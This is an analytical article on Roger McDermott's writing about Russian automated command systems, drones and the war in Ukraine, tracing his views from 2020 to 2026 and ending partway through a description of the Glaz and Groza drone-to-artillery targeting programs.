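# Roger McDermott on Russian military automation and drones in the war against Ukraine

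## What McDermott had said about Russia's high-tech forces before the invasion

Roger N. McDermott is a specialist on the Russian armed forces who writes about how they think, plan and equip themselves. He wrote his 2022 book as a senior fellow of the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute on Eurasia. *Roger N. McDermott*, his contributor profile at the British defence institute RUSI, gives his current post as senior fellow at the Saratoga Foundation, also in Washington. He relies mostly on Russian-language military journals and newspapers, with some interviews. These sources are good evidence of how Russian officers want a system to work, but weaker evidence of whether it works that way.

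McDermott set out most of his views on what these forces could do in two works. *The Russian Military Decision-Making Process & Automated Command and Control* (October 2020), a study he wrote with Charles Bartles, a US lieutenant colonel, explains how Russian commanders reach decisions and how computers should speed them up. His book *Russia's Path to the High-Tech Battlespace* (2022) collects seven chapters on Russia's modernisation since 2008. It came out five months after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and he says in the preface that the war alone cannot settle the matter. But he had largely written the chapters before the invasion. The one on networks draws on discussions in October 2020, and the one on Syria draws on interviews in January 2021.

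### How an automated command system should work

Command and control (C2) means the people, procedures and equipment commanders use to direct forces. An automated command system (ASU, from its Russian initials) is the software and communications that gather battlefield data, help commanders make decisions and pass on orders.

In the design that McDermott and Bartles describe, a drone or satellite first detects an enemy unit, and the report enters a network that links command posts, headquarters and troops. Software shows the enemy unit and Russia's own units on a digital map. The Russian units also enter their losses, the state of their vehicles, their ammunition and fuel, and their soldiers' morale, and the system totals the figures for the next headquarters. The commander picks a course of action. The software tests it in simulated combat, suggests improvements and sends the orders to laptops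 at company level and tablets in platoons and squads.

A separate family of networks directs strikes on targets. One of them, Strelets, connects observers and headquarters with guns, rockets, missiles, aircraft and ships, and reportedly lets users call for fire from any of them. The two kinds of network reportedly exchange data, though nobody has disclosed how closely they are integrated.

Automation would suit the Russian army in particular because of how it plans battles. In the US Army, a staff works up several plans and the commander chooses one. A Russian commander makes the plan himself, mostly by picking a rehearsed drill from the Combat Regulations and adjusting it, much as a quarterback calls a play. His staff then does the calculations. The main one, the "correlation of forces and means", compares the fighting power of the two sides after adjusting for equipment, training, terrain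 and morale, and gives a probability of success and a rate of advance. Officers used to do this with printed charts and a ruler, but a computer is faster. McDermott and Bartles report that planning a brigade's supply and maintenance once took up to a day and now takes three hours. According to Russian sources, the goal was to produce a complete battle plan in under six hours, compared with eight for the most advanced foreign armies.

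McDermott and Bartles nonetheless concluded that speed was the Russian system's greatest advantage over NATO's, and that automation would increase it. They also thought the system could go wrong, because Russian commanders tend to wait for all the information before they start to decide, and junior commanders have little or no notion of "commander's intent", the NATO practice of telling subordinates the purpose of an order so that they can improvise if communications fail. They expected two networked armies to attack each other's networks, which would hurt Russian commanders more, and noticed that Russia's big exercises did not seem to rehearse this.

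In an annex, McDermott and Bartles reprint a more basic objection, a 2012 text by a pseudonymous Russian military blogger. He points out that a brigade staff has about 35 minutes to compare its options, each with some 40 parameters, and that nobody has reliable numbers to put into the formulas, such as how much a night attack improves the odds if the enemy has better night-vision equipment. McDermott and Bartles introduce him as someone who thinks an algorithmic command system is feasible, but his text reads more like a case against it, at least for small units. He calls it futile and harmful to have a computer compare the options, and wants software that delivers human decisions faster.

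### The systems and their readiness

The centrepiece for the ground troops was the Unified System for Command and Control at the Tactical Level, or YeSU TZ, which President Vladimir Putin ordered in 2000. It had a rough youth. In trials in 2010 soldiers complained that the screens were too cluttered to use, and there was public concern about whether the system would survive combat. At the exercise Kavkaz 2012 testers found more than 200 flaws, of which they put 160 down to human error. The General Staff wanted to cancel the contract, and the politician Dmitry Rogozin saved it. (Blaming the users for most of the faults sits oddly with what the users had said about the screens two years before.)

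After the next Kavkaz exercise, in 2016, the Defence Ministry and the General Staff declared the tests a success. McDermott and Bartles took this as a sign that the developers had fixed "some, if not all" of the technical problems. This is weak evidence, since the institutions that declared the success were also buying the system. Equipping one brigade cost about 8 billion roubles, or $123 million, and there was capacity to equip three brigades a year.

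YeSU TZ was also only one of several systems. The airborne troops had Andromeda-D, the headquarters of armies and corps were receiving Akatsiya-M, and the aerospace forces and naval infantry had their own arrangements. The National Defense Management Center in Moscow sat above them all. It was founded in December 2014 to connect the political leadership, the General Staff and the regional commands in real time. Connecting these systems to each other was the hard part, and the sharpest criticism in the study comes from Russians. Major General I. A. Fedotov complained in 2016 that the branches still ran separate chains of command. A year later, the specialists A. Ya. Oleynikov and I. I. Chusov warned that Russia had no common standard for interoperability, and that without one its forces might lose command and control in a networked war.

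The two authors were more positive about radios. They wrote that the Ground Forces had much improved their once notoriously unreliable communications, but noted that the standard tactical set was still the R-168, whose portable versions were too bulky to use conveniently on foot.

McDermott's strongest language is about organisation. In *The Revolution in Russian Military Decision-Making*, the 2021 Jamestown Foundation paper that became the book's second chapter, he says that reform had cut the stages an order passes through from sixteen to five and left the command apparatus "barely recognizable". That is a real change, but the number of stages doesn't show how fast an order travels when someone is jamming the link.

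### Networks, strike complexes and the sixth generation

Network-centric warfare, an American concept, means fighting with sensors, headquarters and weapons linked so that information moves quickly between them. Russian officers use their own terms, and the key one since the 1990s has been the reconnaissance-strike complex, a linked set of sensors, command posts and long-range weapons that finds and hits targets quickly. McDermott says the idea appealed to the Russian military because it had plenty of firepower but trouble finding targets.

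McDermott acknowledged the obstacles: Russian industry lagged in advanced microcomponents, the services were largely unused to fighting as one force, and the army lacked sergeants with real authority and junior leaders who took the initiative. When Nikolai Makarov, then chief of the General Staff, said in 2010 that Russia would solve the problems of network-centric warfare in two to three years, McDermott called this an over-estimation. He also observed that the fighting in Ukraine from 2014 had shown few signs of network-centric warfare.

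The theorist Vladimir Slipchenko, a general who died in 2005, counted five generations of warfare, each defined by its weapons: blades, gunpowder, rifled guns, automatic weapons and nuclear arms. In the 1991 Gulf War he saw a sixth coming, which would depend on precision weapons and information and involve little ground combat. Its purest form was "non-contact" war, fought from a distance. McDermott quotes Slipchenko's favourite example, the destruction of a railway bridge over a large river. This took about 4,500 sorties and 9,000 bombs in the Second World War, about 90 aircraft with 200 guided bombs in Vietnam, and a single aircraft with one cruise missile in Yugoslavia in 1999.

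The striking arithmetic is for a bridge, which is a fixed target. McDermott lists bad weather and moving targets among the weaknesses of Russian cruise missiles, and both are common in a land war.

His evidence that Russia had entered the sixth generation came from Syria, where it intervened in September 2015. On 7 October of that year, the navy fired 26 Kalibr cruise missiles from the Caspian Sea, the first such strike in Russia's history. Later salvos shrank to 18, then 4, and mostly stayed below ten. McDermott reads this as growing confidence. It could equally reflect smaller targets or a wish to save expensive missiles, and he gives no evidence that favours one explanation over the others. He does call non-contact strikes a fragment of the campaign. Figures he cites from the end of 2017 support this, with 166 long-range cruise missile strikes compared with more than 34,000 air force sorties.

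Most of those sorties dropped unguided bombs. To improve their accuracy, Russia fitted aircraft with the SVP-24, a computer that calculates when to release a bomb using the positions of the aircraft and target, the weather and the bomb's trajectory. The Russian analyst Oleg Falichev said it reduced the normal error from 50–100 metres to 15–20. Michael Kofman, an American specialist, found the improvement limited above 4,000 metres, where Russian crews had to fly to avoid ground fire. McDermott accepted that the system did not match guided weapons but thought critics undervalued it.

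His larger doubt was whether Moscow could make enough Kalibr missiles to get through a serious opponent's defences and still keep a reserve. He stressed that Russia had faced no such opponent in Syria. The manufacturer had produced 47 Kalibrs in the first half of 2016, while the Russian observer Igor Ischenko thought the navy needed around 1,500 ready at any time. At that rate, building the stock would take about 16 years, even if none were fired.

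### Drones and artificial intelligence

Before the invasion, McDermott described Russia's unmanned aerial vehicles (UAVs, or drones) mainly as reconnaissance tools. In Syria they flew over targets right after a strike to check the damage. His chapter on them is subtitled "ISR and Future Strike Capabilities" (ISR stands for intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance). In its summary on the Jamestown Foundation project page, he says that recent conflicts had given the General Staff practical data for deciding what to buy next, including armed drones. In his chapter on networks, he lists weaknesses in armed drones among the problems Russian industry still had to fix.

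The same project page announced a paper on artificial intelligence and robotics, but none of the book's seven chapters is on that subject. The fullest treatment is a summary of the views of Colonel General Vladimir Zarudnitskiy, head of the General Staff's academy, who listed eighteen trends in military technology in January 2021. Zarudnitskiy expected robots to operate in groups, officers to assign them tasks instead of steering them, and self-learning software to help with everything from reconnaissance to strategic forecasting. McDermott called parts of this potentially revolutionary, provided the state took the necessary steps. The automation he himself describes is more modest, covering calculation, maps and the transmission of orders. When he quotes Makarov on software that finds the best option, he adds emphasis to the statement that the commanding officer has the final say.

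### Forecasts that a war could test

Several of his expectations were definite enough for events to confirm or refute.

| Expectation | Source and date | Reservation |
|---|---|---|
| The various ASUs will work together well enough in 2025–30 | McDermott and Bartles, October 2020 | Each service has its own system, and new armoured vehicles will add more |
| The National Defense Management Center will connect fully to lower headquarters by about 2027 | McDermott and Bartles, October 2020; repeated in 2021 | Old institutional habits will take time to overcome |
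| About 40 per cent of Ground Forces units, and all elite units, will have network links by 2030 | McDermott, chapter 3, about October 2020 | The present capability is "limited, embryonic and evolving" |
| Russia will probably use its networked forces for offensive operations on its periphery | McDermott, chapter 3, about October 2020 | Barriers in industry, training and military culture remain |
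| A new reconnaissance-fire system lets units act in real time and makes their fire faster and more accurate | McDermott, chapter 1, May 2021 or later | Chapter 3 still treats linking sensors to weapons as a task ahead |
| Wars between states will be short, with no period of mobilisation | McDermott, chapter 1, May 2021 or later | None in that passage, which follows a forecast by the Soviet marshal Nikolai Ogarkov |
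| In a large-scale war Russia will fight with divisions, regiments and brigades, not battalion tactical groups | McDermott and Bartles, October 2020 | The General Staff does associate such groups with local wars |

The battalion tactical group in the last row is a battalion reinforced with artillery and other arms for a particular task. Russia had used such groups in south-eastern Ukraine after 2014. McDermott and Bartles saw "almost no possibility" of the General Staff assembling a force for large-scale conflict in that way. In an earlier footnote they had defined large-scale warfare, roughly, as any military conflict between states, a definition that would cover an invasion of Ukraine.

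McDermott was already becoming less confident about integration before the war. The book repeats the sentence about the ASUs almost word for word, but changes "will likely" to "could" and moves the start of the window from 2025 to 2027.

It is hard to tell how impressed McDermott was overall. He wrote of a revolution in decision-making and of armed forces "confidently entering the high-tech battlespace", which on its own suggested a formidable army, but the revolution was mostly organisational. In 2020 he and Bartles had said that only part of the force had the automated equipment, and by his timetable most Ground Forces units would still lack network links in 2030.

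## 2022: why he did not treat the invasion as a full test

By the time McDermott's book came out in July 2022, Russia had given up its attempt to take Kyiv. In the preface, McDermott says that nobody can judge Russia's military transformation "exclusively" on that year's war. The transformation grew out of the wars in Chechnya and Georgia and the reforms that began in 2008, and he sees its fundamentals in how far Russia's leaders had recognised that information technology was changing warfare. By that measure, a lost battle proves little, because leaders can understand how war is changing and still have an army that cannot act on it. He adds that the book is not a comprehensive assessment of Russia's conventional capability, but he does make definite claims about capability in it, including faster decisions and more accurate fire.

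Charles Bartles, McDermott's co-author on the 2020 study of automated command, wrote the foreword while the invasion was unfolding. Bartles says that people had seen the Russian army as "ten feet tall" since 2014, and that Ukrainian-friendly sources now made it look four feet tall. He distrusted both pictures. Viewers could not tell whether a video on social media showed a widespread failure or an isolated incident. Most of the information came from the Ukrainian side, while Russian analysts and bloggers had gone quiet because a March 2022 law made "fake news" punishable by up to 15 years in prison. Even if the failures were real, he could not say how much of the trouble came from an inept army rather than from bad intelligence and planning higher up.

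Bartles expected reliable answers only after the fighting stopped. He took as his model the US general Donn Starry, who studied the 1973 Arab-Israeli war in 1977, when the facts had had time to come out. Bartles also pointed out that the Russian military would adapt as it fought, so a lesson from one phase might not apply to the next. This caution was reasonable in the spring of 2022, though it does not rule out narrower questions, such as whether a particular radio or command network worked.

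### What the opening of a war should achieve

By August 2022, with the war still under way, McDermott and Bartles had themselves worked out an explanation of Russia's failure. The first part of *An Assessment of the Initial Period of War* covers military theory and history, and the second covers the invasion.

The initial period of war (IPW) is the Russian concept of a war's opening phase. The Russian Defence Ministry defines it as lasting from several days to several months. During this period, forces already in place try to reach the first strategic goals or create good conditions for the main forces to join. The concept goes back to 19th-century wars, when railways began to shorten the time between mobilising and fighting. In 1870 Prussia moved 400,000 men 550 kilometres in 11 days and hit the French army before it was ready.

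The German attack of June 1941 fixed the idea in the minds of Russian officers. They concluded from it that they should surprise the enemy and seize the initiative first. Their modern example is the 1991 Gulf War, in which the American-led coalition wrecked Iraq's air defences and command system from the air before sending in ground troops. A Russian version would combine massed missile and air strikes with cyberattacks and electronic warfare (EW), the jamming, deceiving or intercepting of an enemy's radio and radar signals.

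Russian theorists give no template for the opening phase of a war, and the army's record in it is poor. General Makhmut Gareev, who headed Russia's Academy of Military Sciences, complained in 2004 that for 150 years politicians had put the army in "unbearable" conditions at the start of its wars, listing examples from the Crimean War to Chechnya in 1994. McDermott and Bartles agree that the army has usually underperformed in this phase.

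### Below the level of war

Moscow called the invasion a "special military operation". In the second part of the study, McDermott and Bartles argue that this term, which most people in the West took as a euphemism, had a military meaning that shaped the plan.

Russian theorists rank military conflicts by scale, from armed conflict through local and regional war to large-scale war. War in the full sense takes several operations and perhaps the mobilisation of the whole country. In a smaller conflict, a single successful operation may decide the outcome. In a 2017 book, the retired general Sergey Batyushkin wrote that such an operation lasts 30 to 60 days, with 10 to 15 days of active fighting.

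McDermott and Bartles rely on two retired colonels to explain the term itself. Vladimir Kvachkov, an ultranationalist with convictions for armed sedition and terrorism, wrote in an open letter of 28 March 2022 that a special operation pursues political goals directly, through the tactical actions of units as small as battalions. Viktor Litvinenko, a respected artillery specialist, wrote in an army journal that July that such an operation aims only to defeat the enemy's military. He considered it a new category of conflict and counted Russia's intervention in Syria as another example. McDermott and Bartles side with Kvachkov, who saw nothing new in special operations, and suggest that they are a kind of armed conflict.

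They argue that the concept of the initial period of war (IPW) belongs to strategy and to war, whereas the Kremlin ordered a smaller, single ground operation to bring about quick regime change. The planners therefore "likely in no way" used the IPW concept, and made no systematic attempt to destroy Ukraine's air defences and command system first.

The argument's weak point is that both colonels published after the invasion, and McDermott and Bartles say the term had no standing definition before it. The two texts show how Russian officers explained the operation afterwards, but they are weak evidence of what the planners had in mind in February. McDermott and Bartles assume that Litvinenko's view matches the government's, because Russia punishes dissent so severely. But the threat of punishment also gave him good reason to find a respectable theory for what the government had already done.

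The two parts of the study are also hard to reconcile. In the first, McDermott and Bartles write that senior officers are so preoccupied with surprise and initiative that it is "near impossible to construe its absence" from the planning for Ukraine. In the second, they consider it unlikely that the General Staff thought in these terms at all. Perhaps the planners wanted surprise and merely left out the massed strikes, but McDermott and Bartles do not say so.

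The classification helps defend one of their pre-war forecasts. In 2020 they saw almost no chance that Russia would fight a large-scale war with battalion tactical groups. A Russian newspaper put the invasion force at 120 such groups, with more than 150,000 troops. If the Kremlin was not planning a large-scale war, the forecast holds, though not under the loose definition they used in 2020.

### Who was to blame

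McDermott and Bartles blame "top senior political-military decision makers" and largely excuse the planners. They also blame President Putin's July 2021 essay, which described Ukraine as a product of the Soviet era. After he published it, an officer could hardly propose a plan that assumed a hostile population and a motivated Ukrainian army.

This is plausible and fits what Gareev had said about politicians and the army. But "political-military" is vague, and the authors do not say which generals it covers. Some of their findings also count against the General Staff. They conclude that the military had not planned for a long conflict, which they find surprising in an army that prides itself on studying history.

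They then argue that little of the failure shows how Russia would fight NATO. Against NATO, they say, Russia would apply the IPW, fight with army groups, divisions and brigades, and strike reinforcements before they could build up. Since the General Staff does not publish its plans for such a war, they infer this from exercises, journal articles and officers' speeches. They also describe the fuller integration of automated command, which the defence management centre in Moscow would oversee, as still a "work in progress". By their account, then, Russia would have fought NATO in 2022 with an unfinished command system.

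### Five days in February

For the first two days of the invasion, McDermott and Bartles draw mainly on social media. For the next three days, they use reports that a small group of retired US Army specialists compiled from open sources, many of them Ukrainian. Bartles had warned against much the same kind of evidence in the foreword.

- **24 February:** Russian troops crossed the border from several directions, beginning at 4.35 in the morning, and missiles hit airbases across Ukraine from about 5 a.m. Most of the fire that day came from ground weapons such as artillery and rockets. Russian aircraft appeared singly or in pairs, and none flew at night. In the afternoon, helicopters landed troops at Hostomel airport near Kyiv, losing three of their number early in the attack.
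- **25 February:** Sabotage teams from military intelligence tried to infiltrate Kyiv and other cities. Columns bunched up on the roads, well ahead of their supplies, with tanks and infantry travelling separately.
- **26 February:** Vehicles were running out of fuel. Fifteen transport aircraft took off from the airborne base at Pskov and turned back. Air strikes shifted from mainly military targets to civilian infrastructure.
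- **27 February:** Ukrainian troops destroyed armoured vehicles inside Mykolaiv and used Turkish Bayraktar drones against convoys west of Kherson. Ramzan Kadyrov, the pro-Kremlin head of Chechnya, complained in public that the tactics were too slow.
- **28 February:** The effort moved from toppling the government to seizing territory, with heavy rocket fire on residential parts of Kharkiv.

McDermott and his co-author write that Russian units "did not fight in combined arms formations", contrary to Russian doctrine, and that there seemed to be no plan at all. They do record one success of modernisation, in that Russian soldiers had much better helmets, body armour and clothing than in 2014.

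Drones are a small part of this account. Russian drones reportedly struck Ukrainian tanks at Kryvyi Rih on the first day, and Ukrainians reportedly shot at Russian drones with shoulder-fired missiles. The drones that visibly affected the fighting were Ukraine's Bayraktars, which helped to stall the advance towards Odesa. The study contains no conclusion about Russia's own drones.

### Missiles, jamming and cyberattacks

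Russia reportedly fired more than 100 missiles in the first few hours and 320 on a single day early in the invasion. Ukraine's President Volodymyr Zelensky put the total at 2,154 by early May, or nearly 30 a day. Before the war, McDermott worried that Russia could not make enough Kalibr cruise missiles. Zelensky's total includes other types, so it does not show whether Russia had enough Kalibrs. McDermott and Bartles nevertheless concluded that Russia had "plenty of missiles" and used many of them badly. Ukraine's air defences and command system were still working in May.

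McDermott and Bartles's explanation is that Moscow divided the missiles among various commands and let each commander choose targets for his own mission. Nobody ranked the targets for the campaign as a whole. This matters for the pre-war assessments because a reconnaissance-strike complex and the networks behind it were meant to let commanders share targets and weapons. They treat the lack of coordination as a result of the limited plan. It could also mean that the networks were inadequate, and the study does not rule this out.

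Russia's EW record was more mixed. Two Ukrainian commanders told the American writer Dan Rice that Russian jamming was "vicious and effective" at the start of the battle for Kyiv. Ukrainian units often used runners when their communications went down. The commanders also rated Russia's artillery, EW and drones as more numerous and superior in every way. This praise is more convincing because it comes from the side that won the battle, and it suggests that some of the equipment McDermott had written about did what he expected. But Russia did not turn these local successes into a wider success.

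Much the same happened with the cyberattacks. Microsoft reported that Russian military intelligence used destructive software called FoxBlade against hundreds of Ukrainian military and government networks the day before the invasion. Another attack disabled modems on Viasat's KA-SAT satellite network and disrupted communications in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Neither attack changed the outcome of the first days. McDermott and Bartles offer several possible reasons without choosing between them: Russia was weaker in cyberwarfare than expected, Ukraine was stronger, Moscow was holding some capability back, or the planners never meant to use such attacks on a large scale.

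### Would the doctrine have worked?

McDermott and Bartles base their whole argument on a counterfactual, that Moscow would likely have had "far greater success" if it had treated Ukraine as a serious opponent and applied the IPW. The claim has some merit. Russia sent tanks and infantry down the roads separately, short of fuel and with the air defences ahead of them intact. That was a bad way to use any army, and a better plan would surely have reduced Russia's losses.

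The claim of "far greater success" is harder to accept, partly because of the history in the study's own first part. In Georgia in 2008, the General Staff had a two-year-old war plan and a much weaker opponent, yet the air force failed to control the sky and admitted losing four aircraft. Russia reformed its forces afterwards, so the 2008 war is not conclusive evidence of what they could do in 2022. But McDermott and Bartles go further and state that the invading army had "no systemic weakness" predisposing it to fail. They offer no evidence for this, and it is hard to reconcile with their own 2020 account, which said that the force's command systems did not yet work together.

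A massed opening strike would also have required the air force to find Ukraine's mobile air defences and attack them with large, coordinated formations, by day and night. Its ability to do this was in doubt. The doctrine might have helped if aircraft flew in ones and twos because nobody had ordered more, but it would have made little difference if crews and headquarters could not manage more. The study's evidence fits either explanation, so the argument is a reason not to reject the pre-war assessments because of the opening failures, but it is not evidence that they were correct.

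That protection was also short-lived, because as of August 2022, the authors wrote, the conflict had become at least a "local war" in Russian terms. In September, *Defining the "Special Military Operation"* (McDermott and Bartles, 2022), a review for the NATO Defense College taken from the same study, added that Russian theorists now seemed to regard the conflict as a "war", and that Moscow probably kept the old name because dropping it would mean admitting failure. From then on, nobody could attribute Russia's performance to a plan for a quick operation. The conflict was still not a war with NATO, but it was an offensive on Russia's periphery, the kind of operation for which McDermott had predicted Russia would probably use its networked forces.

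Communications equipment should work whatever the generals call the conflict. In 2020 the two authors had written that the Ground Forces' communications were much improved. In the first weeks of the invasion, Russian units often talked over unencrypted radios and ordinary mobile phones, and Ukrainians and amateur listeners overheard them. Those calls would still have been unencrypted with better political guidance, although more warning might have given the troops time to prepare.

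The drone evidence supports McDermott more strongly. As the fighting in the east became an artillery war, Russian forces used the Orlan-10, a small reconnaissance drone, to find targets for their guns and correct their fire. This was a modest, working version of the link between sensors and weapons that he had described, and it matched his view of Russian drones as mainly reconnaissance tools. It needed only a drone, a crew and an artillery battery that could communicate, which is much simpler than a network joining the whole force.

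In June 2022, Samuel Bendett, an American expert on Russian military robotics, published a review of earlier analysis of the subject. McDermott and Bartles, however, do not list their own 2020 study in the bibliography of either part, and they do not say whether the command networks it described had reached the troops who invaded Ukraine.

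## 2025 to August 2026: political control, drones and the problem of command

McDermott returned to the failed invasion in August 2025 with a report for the Saratoga Foundation, *Fractured Strategy: A Systems View of Russia's Early Failure in Ukraine*. A search under his name found nothing on the subject from 2023 or 2024. In 2022 he and Bartles had looked for the cause of the failure largely in Russian military terminology. In the new report he treats the Kremlin, the army and its supplies as one system, and tries to show how a political mistake spread through it.

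The problems began with the Kremlin's belief that Ukraine would not resist. In extracts reproduced in National Security Journal's *Russia’s Military is ‘Fundamentally Vulnerable’*, McDermott calls the resulting "special military operation" a "political fiction". A government that denies being at war has trouble justifying calling up its reserves, and Putin did not order even a partial mobilisation until September 2022. The army therefore went in without the legal basis, structure or manpower for a large war. The opening blow that Russian doctrine calls for lacked "mass, depth, and synchronization".

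One failure then led to another. Supply units had prepared for a short "road march", so ambushes easily blocked them and the offensive stalled. The battalion tactical groups had too few soldiers and no spare capacity. Commanders on the spot might have worked around some of these problems, but a "hyper-centralized" command left them little room to try. In *Anatomy Of A Failed War*, the blogger Jonathan Low (2025) reproduces Alex Raufoglu's *Kyiv Post* article on the report. Raufoglu, who also interviewed McDermott, quotes his conclusion that the failure was "unavoidable under the conditions it imposed upon itself".

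McDermott writes that the limited operation made strategic surprise impossible, because Western intelligence had tipped off the world. This step in his argument is weak, since Western governments had watched the troops gather at the border, and a full mobilisation would have been even easier to spot.

### Tight coupling and networks

In the interview, McDermott describes the war as a "tightly coupled, politically constrained machine meeting a flexible, networked opponent". Tight coupling is a term from research on industrial accidents. In a tightly coupled system, such as a chemical plant, the parts depend on each other so directly that a fault in one spreads before anyone can contain it. The dash for Kyiv fits this description because the tanks depended on fuel trucks that needed safe roads to reach them.

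A networked force, in this sense, has many people who can act without waiting for one another. Ukraine's junior officers could make quick decisions, and civilians reported Russian movements through secure messaging apps. If Russia silenced some of them, the rest could carry on.

Before the war, McDermott mostly used "network" to mean equipment, and Russia was the side trying to build one. By 2025 his use of the word had more to do with who was allowed to make decisions. This change complicates his older argument, because a single automated system connecting every sensor to every gun would make units more dependent on one another, unless they could also fight without it.

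"Tightly coupled" does not fit everything that went wrong, either. McDermott also lists "fragmented inter-service coordination" among the causes, and services that barely coordinate are loosely coupled. Perhaps Russian units depended heavily on orders and supplies from above but had few links with each other. That would reconcile the two claims, but it is a more specific diagnosis than his phrase suggests.

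### What changed after 2022

McDermott still traces the failure to the politicians' choice of a limited operation, and still thinks this deprived the army of the initial period of war (IPW) that its doctrine requires. But in 2022 he and Bartles had treated the "special military operation" as a genuine military category that most people in the West mistook for a euphemism. Calling it a "political fiction" is much closer to that Western view.

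The larger change is in McDermott's view of the army itself. In 2022 he and his co-author found "no systemic weakness" that predisposed the invading force to fail. In 2025 he writes of a "systemic collapse", with errors of "doctrine, force design, and systemic logic". He calls the collapse unavoidable only under the Kremlin's conditions, but those conditions do not fully explain it, because Russia had designed its force and centralised its command long before February 2022. Russian lieutenants were not used to deciding for themselves, and a better political decision that month would not have changed that.

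This looks like a real and sensible revision. It is harder to tell how far McDermott changed his mind, because Bartles did not co-write the new report. McDermott himself stresses continuity, telling the *Kyiv Post* that the Russian system remains "centrally controlled and politically bounded, exactly the fragility I highlighted at the outset". If "the outset" means 2022, he is partly right, since the studies of that year stressed the political limits but largely excused the system.

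### "Materially" but not "conceptually"

McDermott also told the *Kyiv Post* that Russia had adapted "materially" since 2022 but not "conceptually". The Kremlin had worked around its own restrictions by mobilising the economy and manpower piecemeal, which avoided the political and legal consequences of declaring war. The system had become "harder, thicker, and more industrial", but the same people still controlled it.

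Whether McDermott is right depends on what he means by "conceptually", which he does not define in the interview. According to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Russian Military* (2025), Russia has revised the structure, equipment and tactics of its units at every level, from groups of forces down to companies, to fight a positional war. *Russia's Attritional Theory of Victory in Ukraine* (Hamel, 2026) describes a change of strategy as well, from a failed attempt to remove Ukraine's leadership to a campaign of exhaustion. These are conceptual changes in the ordinary sense of the word. McDermott's claim is more plausible if it covers only central control and the refusal to declare war.

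The Institute for the Study of War also judges that the Russian force is now probably incapable of effective large-scale manoeuvre. This slightly supports McDermott's argument, though the loss of so many trained men and armoured vehicles would also explain that inability.

McDermott did not conclude that Ukraine would win. He said the outcome would depend less on particular weapons than on which side better turned resources into timely effects while absorbing shock (a subject he took up again in September 2026). Ukraine's "decentralized excellence" needed a steady supply of ammunition, electricity through the winter and constant adaptation in drones and electronic warfare (EW). RUSI's *Russia’s Selective Adaptation*, from July 2026, similarly cautions that Russia's painful regrouping could still succeed, depending on whether Ukraine can hold its ground.

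### The last mile of command

A year after the report, McDermott (2026) addressed command directly in *Drones Have Changed the Battlefield*, an article of 13 August for the Modern War Institute at West Point. He grants that the technology has changed a great deal. Drones watch movement far beyond the front line. First-person-view drones, which a pilot steers through an onboard camera, allow an immediate attack after a brief sighting, and digital networks carry images and orders very quickly. But the command problem, as McDermott uses the term, is that commanders still have to make units do what they intend when those units are tired, frightened and often out of contact.

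In analysing the problem of command, McDermott draws on the Russian theorist Aleksandr Svechin, whose account of leading a regiment in the First World War he had recently edited and translated. Svechin wrote that a regimental commander must translate the high command's plans into the "language of life". McDermott calls the gap between an order and its execution the "last mile of command".

In August 1915, during fighting around Buividy, headquarters ordered Svechin to hold his forward position and protect a neighbouring corps, but the order arrived hours after his regiment had begun to withdraw. Division headquarters then sent him something close to a reprimand. When Svechin confronted the division commander, he learned that the commander approved of what he had done and that the staff had written the rebuke largely to protect itself in its dealings with the other formation. Faster communications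 would have solved the problem of the late order, but would not have stopped the staff from writing rebukes to protect itself.

McDermott contrasts this with the night of 29–30 August. Communications had broken down and higher headquarters did not clearly understand the situation, yet Svechin's battalion commanders organised a withdrawal so well that he mostly watched. McDermott calls this decentralised command in practice, but adds that it requires capable subordinates, because decentralisation produces disorder without them.

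Drones can make part of the problem worse. A brigade commander can now watch live video of a fight that only a company or platoon commander would once have seen, and he may be tempted to start giving that company orders. But he still can't see much of what he needs to know. McDermott points out that a blue icon on a screen shows where a company is, but not whether its leader has slept in 48 hours or whether two of its platoons have lost their best sergeants.

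The automated command system (ASU) described in the 2020 study was meant to record even soldiers' morale, and McDermott and Bartles then considered speed the Russian system's greatest advantage. In 2026 McDermott writes that a force has "merely accumulated data" if it wins the contest for information but cannot turn that information into sound decentralised action.

McDermott says little about artificial intelligence and does not discuss any particular AI system, Russian or Ukrainian. He lists it among the technologies that future armies will find indispensable, and proposes assessing all of them partly by whether they improve a commander's judgement. He also asks whether units can keep operating when the network degrades, and whether exercises test this.

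The article gives little detail about the present war and names no unit, battle or officer from either side. McDermott takes his detailed evidence from one Russian regiment in 1915 and his standard of good command from US Army doctrine. He says that Russian forces have substantially changed how they use drones, EW and strikes, but that this does not correct their weaknesses in leadership and initiative. An army, he writes, "can become better at using drones while remaining weak at command". This is surely possible, but he gives no evidence from the current war that it has happened in Russia's army.

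### The system Russia stopped putting first

Kateryna Bondar (2026) provides more evidence in *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare*, a study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington. She draws on Russian military journals, official statements, and more than 150 Telegram channels and groups linked to volunteer engineers and military developers. She finds that Russia has shifted its priority from a single, comprehensive ASU to smaller programs for particular tasks, above all managing drones.

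McDermott and Bartles thought the unified tactical system YeSU TZ had overcome at least some of its faults by 2016, but Bondar writes that it "never lived up to that promise". Despite the official success of the 2016 tests, reports from the field suggested that its data links were unreliable, integration between units was uneven and it had little resistance to jamming.

Bondar attributes the wider failure more to organisation than to technology. The Defence Ministry spent two decades writing standards, and in 2013 it adopted a Russian operating system, Astra Linux, for its command software. But it relied on Soviet-era institutes that are good at missiles and jamming equipment and poor at modern software. Developers used paper questionnaires to gather requirements from many organisations that had no clear responsibility for the data. This fits McDermott's view that better technology does not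 fix a bad organisation, though the problem here is how the ministry buys software rather than how senior officers treat junior ones.

The troops improvised in the meantime. They navigated with AlpineQuest, an app for hikers, and in early 2025 a version containing spyware circulated among them. They streamed drone video and coordinated attacks over Discord, a chat service for gamers, which many units kept using after the Russian authorities banned it in 2024. By early 2025 Russian military scholars were openly saying that Russia was one and a half to two years behind Ukraine, which already had a working battlefield system called Delta.

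### From a drone sighting to an artillery strike

Glaz ("eye") and Groza ("thunderstorm") are two linked programs whose developer remains unknown. The available evidence suggests that work on them took place in 2023 and that units tried them in early 2024. By August 2025 they were in fairly wide use among drone teams and artillery batteries. In Bondar's description, a strike runs as follows:

1. A drone pilot searches for targets with Glaz running on the drone's remote controller, often one for an ordinary commercial drone.
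2. The pilot puts the crosshair on a target and marks it with one click. Glaz works out the coordinates from the drone's flight data.
3. Glaz sends them to a second member of the team, whose tablet runs Groza, and the target appears on a digital map.
4. Groza looks up the firing tables for the gun or mortar and calculates the range, direction and elevation.
5. A fire direction officer sends these figures to the crew, which fires.
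6. The pilot moves the crosshair to where the first round landed and, if it missed, sends a correction. Groza turns this into new firing data.

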